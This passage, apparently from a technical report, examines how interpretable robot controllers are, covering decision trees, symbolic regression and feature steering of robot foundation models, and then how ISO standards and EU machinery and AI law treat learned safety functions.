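| 0 to 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0 to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.5 to 1 m/s |
| Above 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

Anyone can read this tree, but its output is off by up to 0.25 m/s. Adding questions would reduce the error but make the tree longer. For an arm with 14 state variables, an accurate tree may be too large for anyone to follow.

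If the network still controls the robot and engineers use the tree only to explain it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two differ. Maier and colleagues object that agreement with the network shows only agreement with another black box. If the tree controls the robot instead, it explains its own commands exactly and should be judged by its performance. This tree would make the hand jerk at 0.5 m, where its command drops from 0.75 to 0.25 m/s.

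Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, built from operations that people choose in advance. For the two-unit network, it could find "x, limited to the range 0 to 1", which matches the network everywhere. When applied to measurements from a robot arm, it produces an analytic model whose form comes from software instead of a physicist.

A short formula can fit the data and still be wrong outside the range the data covers. The torque that holds the 3 kg box at angle q is 14.7·cos(q). If the arm has only moved within 0.3 rad of level, the formula 14.7·(1 − q²/2) fits the data to within 0.005 newton-metres, far below sensor noise, and avoids the cosine. With the arm pointing straight up, where the true torque is zero, this formula gives −3.4 newton-metres. Being able to read the formula helps here only if the reader knows enough mechanics to suspect it is wrong.

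### Reading and steering robot foundation models

A decision tree or a short formula is unlikely to summarise a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead look inside such models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. If changing a feature changes the robot's movement in the expected way, the feature is a cause of that movement and not just correlated with it.

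Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and researchers can guess the vector's meaning from the words it makes more likely. They picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "fast" and held their activity at a chosen level. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced hand movements on average 28% larger than the "slow" groups.

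On a real UR5 arm, "low" gave the lowest paths and "slow" the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" gave results much like those with no intervention. In the speed test, the steered commands were computed but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones, so it never slowed down. A "slow" setting of this kind makes slow movement more likely but doesn't ensure that the hand stays below 0.8 m/s.

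Single neurons often respond to several concepts, so other researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. But a hand's position takes three numbers to describe, and an autoencoder tends to split it across several directions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature a small block of dimensions. One block in the model π0.5 tracked the hand's position in space, although the model is given joint angles, not the hand's position.

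To test steering, the researchers told the robot to pick up one object and edited the features of the object's name so that it would pick up another. The robot placed the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with the new method's features, compared with 45 of 60 with the autoencoder's. However, when the researchers edited image features, the autoencoder's edits carried over better to new scenes.

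The same study comes closest to tracing a behaviour back to its source. One feature of π0.5 was active whenever the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers found the training segments that activated it, retrained the model without learning from the actions there (1.38% of the training tokens), and then closed the gripper by hand to see how long the robot took to reopen it:

| Training data removed | Time to reopen | Success in ordinary trials |
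|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 s | 90% |
| Random segments | 4.3 s | 100% |
| Segments chosen by an influence estimate | 5.7 s | 100% |
| Segments chosen by the feature | 12.9 s | 100% |

The paper's text gives different times, a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, but the effect is large either way. The experiment shows that engineers can find and remove a useful behaviour, recovery, while the task still works, but nobody has yet shown in this way that they can remove a dangerous one.

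Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, investigated why such models fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. They recorded activity during one task from the layers that generate movement, and wrote it into the same layers during another task. In simulation, π0.5 followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, while two other models did so 52% and 57% of the time. On a real UR10e arm, the injected task replaced the requested one in all 26 runs when the tasks were swapped in one direction, and in 18 of 26 runs in the other. Injecting random activity of the same strength had this effect in one of 48 runs.

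When the team moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs with the injection, but went to the new position without it. The movement layers therefore store a target as coordinates, but the model can still update that target from the camera image. Grant and colleagues go further than this evidence supports when they conclude that the model replays movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain its failures.

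Their other results show that reading a model's internal activity without intervening on it can mislead. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from this activity with over 99% accuracy, yet π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to do it. An engineer who found the instruction inside the model might wrongly conclude that the model was following it. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases tested, depending on the model, probably because several features represent the same concept.

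*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by choosing the features in advance and comparing the values read from the model with known true values. This approach suits robots well because sensors can measure the hand's actual position.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes. In Rudin's view, a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

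Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. Rudin proposes, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates it, that anyone who uses a black box for such decisions should first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

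Oh replies that an approximate explanation can still produce knowledge if people treat it as approximate and test what follows from it. Oh is defending explanations used in scientific research, where a wrong hypothesis wastes an experiment but doesn't injure anyone. The argument partly applies to robots too, because engineers can feed logged inputs back into a network, change one, and see whether the command changes. But Oh also cites proofs that finding explanations both simple and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models, which supports Rudin's first step.

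The second step depends on the kind of data. Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful variables and accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, although some interpretability can be built into image models too. Joint angles and torques are structured data, so the argument is strong for the part of a controller that computes torques but much weaker for finding a box in a camera image. Even with structured data, the network's average error in the plain-drone test was about a quarter lower than the analytic controller's, and engineers could disagree about whether that is "similar".

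An analytic model doesn't automatically meet Rudin's standard either. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, but the seven-joint arm model has 98 unknowns. People can follow only a small part of the model at a time, such as the gravity term in the payload example.

Engineers can apply Rudin's rule to part of a robot. With a safety shield, a network may set the goals while explicit equations determine when the robot stops. An investigator can then trace every stop to a predicted contact and an energy limit, even though nobody can explain why the network set a particular goal.

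### Do explanations help the people nearby?

Most user studies of robot explanations measure what people say about the robot. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and faculty members watched a mobile robot that explained its navigation, and two thirds agreed that the explanations increased their trust. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between trust in an assistive robot and satisfaction with its explanations. The trust and satisfaction scores both came from questionnaires, so a person who simply liked the robot would probably rate both highly.

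*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied the robot's behaviour experimentally, which provides stronger evidence. Explainability significantly affected trust in the robot's performance and morals, but not anxiety. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 people looked at a picture of a kitchen robot and rated how useful six types of explanation would be. None of these measures shows whether a person would move out of the way in time.

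*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) tested how well people could predict a robot's behaviour. Participants who saw example movements chosen to explain the robot predicted its behaviour more accurately overall and predicted its goal faster. Goal predictions were 96% accurate by the end, but the participants did not become more certain overall.

If an explanation raises a worker's trust in a robot arm but the worker still predicts its behaviour poorly, they may stand closer to it than before. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a review, cites evidence that robot explanations can fail to improve either understanding or decisions, though explanations at several levels of detail did improve comprehension in one study. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats the gap between what people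 report and how they perform on tests as the key to judging explanations of black boxes.

Showing a co-worker the arm's next movement is likely to help them more than explaining why it is moving that way. Either kind of controller can do this if it plans ahead, for instance by projecting the planned path onto the bench.

### Proof without understanding, and understanding without proof

People can prove that a neural network is safe without understanding how it works. The neural controller that balances a pole on a cart has a proven region of attraction, but that region doesn't show what any neuron contributes or why the cart first rolls left.

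Wei and Liu found the same separation between proof and understanding when they used a neural model of a vehicle. Engineers can design a safety rule for an analytic model by hand, using their understanding of the dynamics. The neural model was too hard to interpret for that, so Wei and Liu had software search for the rule's parameters. Their proof, described in the section on model error, didn't require anyone to understand the model.

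In the same study, the simulated vehicle braked too late and crashed when it followed a rule that anyone can understand, which used only the distance to the obstacle. The arm at the bench would also brake too late under the rule "approach at 1 m/s and brake when the gap is 5 cm". A worker can memorise that rule and an engineer can predict every movement it produces, but an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop from that speed, so it would hit a motionless hand at 0.71 m/s.

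## How safety standards and law treat each kind of controller

A safety assessor would need to calculate only the stopping distance to reject an arm that brakes when the gap is 5 cm. It would not matter whether equations or a neural network moved the arm, because assessors concentrate on its safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that eliminates or reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. For the arm at the bench, "stop before the hand reaches the worker" is a safety function, but "put the box on the shelf" is not. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that safety functions work reliably enough for the risk they cover.

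### How engineers certify a safety function

Certification begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching across the arm's path to save time. For each hazard, they judge how bad the injury would be, how often people are near the robot and whether someone could get out of the way. ISO 13849, one of the standards the certification company TÜV Rheinland names for robots, converts these judgements into a required performance level from a to e.

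Suppose the arm could crush a finger, the worker stands beside it all day, and a person who sees it coming can usually pull away. The safety function must then meet level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If people could hardly ever pull away, it would have to meet level e, which has a limit ten times lower. At one failure per million hours, a single robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure about once every 114 years, and 1,000 such robots would have almost nine a year.

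Engineers then need evidence about the hardware. Parts break at random, and their makers publish failure rates. Suppose a safety controller fails dangerously twice per million hours, which is too often for level d. If it detects 90% of these failures by testing itself, and stops the arm in time, the rate of dangerous failures drops to 0.2 per million hours. Engineers call this percentage the diagnostic coverage. They often also add a second computer so that one broken part can't disable the safety function.

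Design errors need different evidence from hardware failures. If the formula for the braking distance leaves out the weight of the box the arm is carrying, two computers running it will both stop the arm too late, and no self-test will report a fault. Failure-rate tables don't cover such systematic errors. Engineers try to prevent them by writing down each requirement, asking independent colleagues to review the design, and testing the software against every requirement.

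A trained network's mistakes are also systematic. If a detector misses crouching workers, every copy of it will miss them, even when the hardware works perfectly.

### The evidence each design can supply

The separation distance described in the section on injury limits is easy to assess. An assessor can measure the robot's reaction time and braking rate, look up the assumed speed of the worker, and compare the code with the formula line by line. If a neural network had to keep this distance by itself, nobody could trace the requirement to particular weights. The network's maker could offer test results and, if the network is small and has simple inputs, a proof from a verifier.

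With a safety shield, the maker doesn't need to explain the network or prove it safe, provided the network can't bypass the shield or slow it down. The shield therefore needs its own memory and guaranteed computing time.

| Evidence | Analytic safety function | Network alone | Network behind a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures | Failure rates and self-tests | The same, but for a larger computer | Needed for the shield, its sensors and the brakes |
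| Design errors | Line-by-line review, tests, often a proof | Tests; proofs for small networks | Review and proof of the shield |
| Reason for a stop | Traceable to a term in an equation | Usually unknown | Traceable to the shield's check |
| Main weakness | Wrong model, such as a missing payload | Situations missing from training | Wrong model or an undetected person |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers both arrangements with a network: AI inside a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It also covers AI as a design tool, which would include a language model that writes the shield's code.

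### International standards in December 2026

The first part of ISO 10218, the standard that contains the contact limits, covers the robot itself and treats it as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Manufacturers usually show that they comply through calculations, measurements and design reviews. The standard doesn't require a mathematical proof about the controller, and a manufacturer may use a neural network to plan movements if the safety functions meet their required levels without relying on the network.

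A technical report such as TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is planned in three parts: requirements, guidance on methods and system designs, and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and it gives specific details on machine learning. The comment period on the ISO/IEC committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. Until the series is published, engineers who put a network inside a safety function have no finished international specification to follow.

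No existing standard fully covers robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for a new standard, which BSI published, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, so cutting the power is not a safe way to stop them.

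In mid-2026, ISO was reviewing a committee draft of a safety standard that would cover humanoid robots. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public and leaves out robots that a person steers continuously by remote control. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into workplaces. The German standards body, DIN, lists a parallel European project, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which began in January 2026. The ISO panel expects to publish by mid-2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Companies that put humanoids into factories before then have to argue that the robots are safe without a standard written for them.

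### Self-evolving safety functions in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers may assess most machines for compliance themselves, but according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories always need third-party assessment. Two of these cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether sold as separate components or built into a machine.

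If a conventional sensor detects people near the arm, its manufacturer can therefore certify it without outside help by following harmonised standards. These are European standards, and the law presumes that a product that follows them complies. If the sensor does the same job with self-evolving machine learning, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, has to examine it. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit this examination to the learning system, so the rest of the arm doesn't need it. A type certificate lasts at most five years, and any change that may affect compliance, probably including retraining a detector, needs additional approval.

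The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and most trained networks stop learning before they go on sale. In an article from Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek argues that the term covers these frozen networks because their behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from that reading. But the regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which supports a narrower reading because a frozen network doesn't evolve.

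The Slotine-Li controller, by contrast, updates its estimate of the payload while it works. It isn't clear whether regulators would call this machine learning, but either way, a machine may not change the settings of its own safety functions if this could create a hazard. Suppose the arm holds a 2 kg box, and the speed limit with that load is 0.65 m/s for brief contact with a trapped forearm. If the safety function relied on the mass estimate, and the estimate wrongly fell to zero, the arm could move at 0.80 m/s. Engineers can avoid this by basing the speed limit on the heaviest permitted box and using the adaptive estimate only to follow the path.

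Official guidance hasn't settled the definition. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission released four chapters of its guide in the autumn of 2026, but the editors had not fully approved the text on AI-based safety functions. Less than seven weeks before the rules apply, the maker of a person detector with frozen weights can't be sure whether the detector needs a notified body's assessment. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding even when it is finished.

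### What manufacturers have to document

Under the European Union's regulation, neither a hardware fault nor an error in the logic of a control system may lead to a hazardous situation. The required documentation is less demanding and consists of items such as design calculations, tests and inspections. A proof could serve as a design calculation, but the regulation doesn't require one.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to show its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. The machine must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year so that authorities can check compliance. For a shield, the record could contain the predicted contact and the energy limit that triggered each stop. For a network, it could contain the camera images and the resulting commands. An investigator could run the network on those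 images again but might still not find out why it failed to detect someone.

Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software. The regulation defines source code as unambiguous and understandable to humans. Inspecting the code works well for the equations in a shield. The code that runs a neural network may be short and clear, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights that no inspector can understand by reading them.

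### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it places extra duties on systems classed as high-risk. An AI safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the act and EU machinery law. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) writes that the European Parliament sought to exempt industrial products from the act, arguing that a second set of rules would duplicate costs. The dispute nearly ended the negotiations. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German occupational-safety body KAN also calls the change for machinery contentious and notes that it came at short notice.

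Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, but the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

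Until the Commission has its own standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers may use those for the AI Act, but few exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, counts one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which concerns quality management. This standard can help a company organise its work, but it doesn't test whether a network recognises a crouching worker.

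The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system that only improves performance or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger people. A network that moves the bench arm without a shield would probably qualify, because it could injure someone if it failed. It might not qualify if an effective shield were in place. Engineers who separate the controller that performs the task from the mechanism that keeps people safe may therefore have fewer legal duties, as well as an easier safety proof.

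| Document | Formal proof | Explanation | Tests and other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Not required | Information for users | Risk assessment, calculations, measurements |
| TR 5469 | No requirements | No requirements | Describes possible methods |
| TS 22440 and ISO 25785-1 | Still in draft | Still in draft | Still in draft |
| Machinery Regulation | Not required | Planned actions and reasons, where relevant | Calculations, tests, inspections, decision records |
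| AI requirements for machinery, by August 2028 | Not in the AI Act's rules | Output that users can interpret | Data quality, accuracy, monitoring after sale |

### Safety computers and person detection

Suppliers propose to certify robots that use learned models by combining conventional safety hardware with neural perception. NVIDIA sells a platform for this called Halos. According to the company, its robot computer contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, a level in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 that requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Software can also divide the main computer into one part for AI and another for safety-critical programs.

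That figure concerns the electronics. Suppose a neural detector runs on a computer that never fails but misses one approaching worker in 10,000, and workers approach ten times an hour. The robot would overlook somebody about once every thousand hours, a thousand times the rate that level d allows for dangerous failures. Not every miss would cause an injury, but more reliable electronics wouldn't reduce the number of misses.

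NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods can't work once robots leave their cages, and that AI-driven safety is the solution. Experiments with SARA shield contradict the claim about traditional methods, at least for robot arms, because the shield's explicit equations slowed the robot only slightly. They partly support the claim about AI, because the shield needed the position of each human body part. NVIDIA also supplies software that adds fixed cameras around the workplace, which could show a person hidden from the robot's own cameras.

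Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building NVIDIA's platform into its system for detecting people. Mint reports that, for now, Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. NVIDIA's Amit Goel told the newspaper that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This exchange could prevent unnecessary stops, but an assessor would have to check that no message from the learned software can switch off a protective stop.

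NVIDIA also helps write the standards. It says it leads work on IEC 61508 and TS 22440 and contributes to ISO 25785-1. Manufacturers often supply experts for standards committees, but NVIDIA sells safety computers, so it is helping to decide what evidence it must provide for its own products.

Other companies change the robot's body. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse in place, which would reduce the area in which it could hit someone. But if its centre of mass dropped by half a metre, it would still release about 390 joules, some 300 times the energy at which a trapped forearm reaches ISO's force limit. Dexmate's robot has a wheeled base instead of legs, with the battery and electronics inside it. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". The low centre of mass makes that much more plausible than it would be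 for a biped, and engineers can check the claim with ordinary mechanics.

### Reported incidents with humanoids

The same report mentions two incidents that spread widely online. One humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers of humanoids say they know of no one killed or seriously hurt by one of these robots.

The report gives no technical cause for either incident, so it is unclear whether a learned controller was at fault. Both happened in front of the public, where neither ISO 10218 nor the planned ISO 25785-1 would apply. The absence of known serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces and some still work behind barriers. Calculating an injury rate requires the number of hours people have spent within reach of the robots, which the makers' statement doesn't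 include.

### The case for and against statistical evidence

The stricter treatment of learned safety functions has a sound basis. The European Union requires outside assessment only for products that pose a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Learned safety functions currently meet both of these further conditions. The Commission can move a category to the less strict list, so better methods could change how the law treats these functions.

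Testing alone is also slow. By the same arithmetic as for rare injuries, confirming level d takes about three million hours without a failure, or four months of continuous operation for a fleet of 1,000 robots. Making those hours resemble future use is harder for a network than for a relay. Random hardware faults usually affect one robot at a time, but if a factory introduces new work clothes that a detector doesn't recognise, every robot there may fail at the same time.

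But rejecting statistical evidence altogether would be inconsistent, because performance levels are themselves probabilities based on failure data. ISO's contact formula is also unproven, and it underestimated some measured forces. Nobody can yet prove camera-based detection correct, so demanding a formal proof would in effect ban it. Where the state of the art doesn't allow manufacturers to meet an objective, the Machinery Regulation requires them to come as close as possible. This clause gives them some room to rely on statistics, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

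Relying on statistical evidence is easier to justify for a detector than for a controller. A detector can run in the background while a conventional safety function protects the workers, so engineers can collect hours of test data without endangering them. Engineers can also test a retrained detector on the recorded images, but they can't test a new controller this way because its commands would have changed what happened next. Controllers also need less statistical evidence, since a shield can check their commands with equations.

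Combining two sensors can make the testing practical. Suppose the neural detector misses one approach in 10,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same approach once in ten million. At ten approaches an hour, that is once per million hours, the limit for level d. Showing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million approaches without a joint miss, while showing the separate rates takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss for the detector and 3,000 for the scanner. But the misses may not be independent, since a worker crouching behind a stack of boxes could be hidden from both sensors, so engineers have to establish independence separately.
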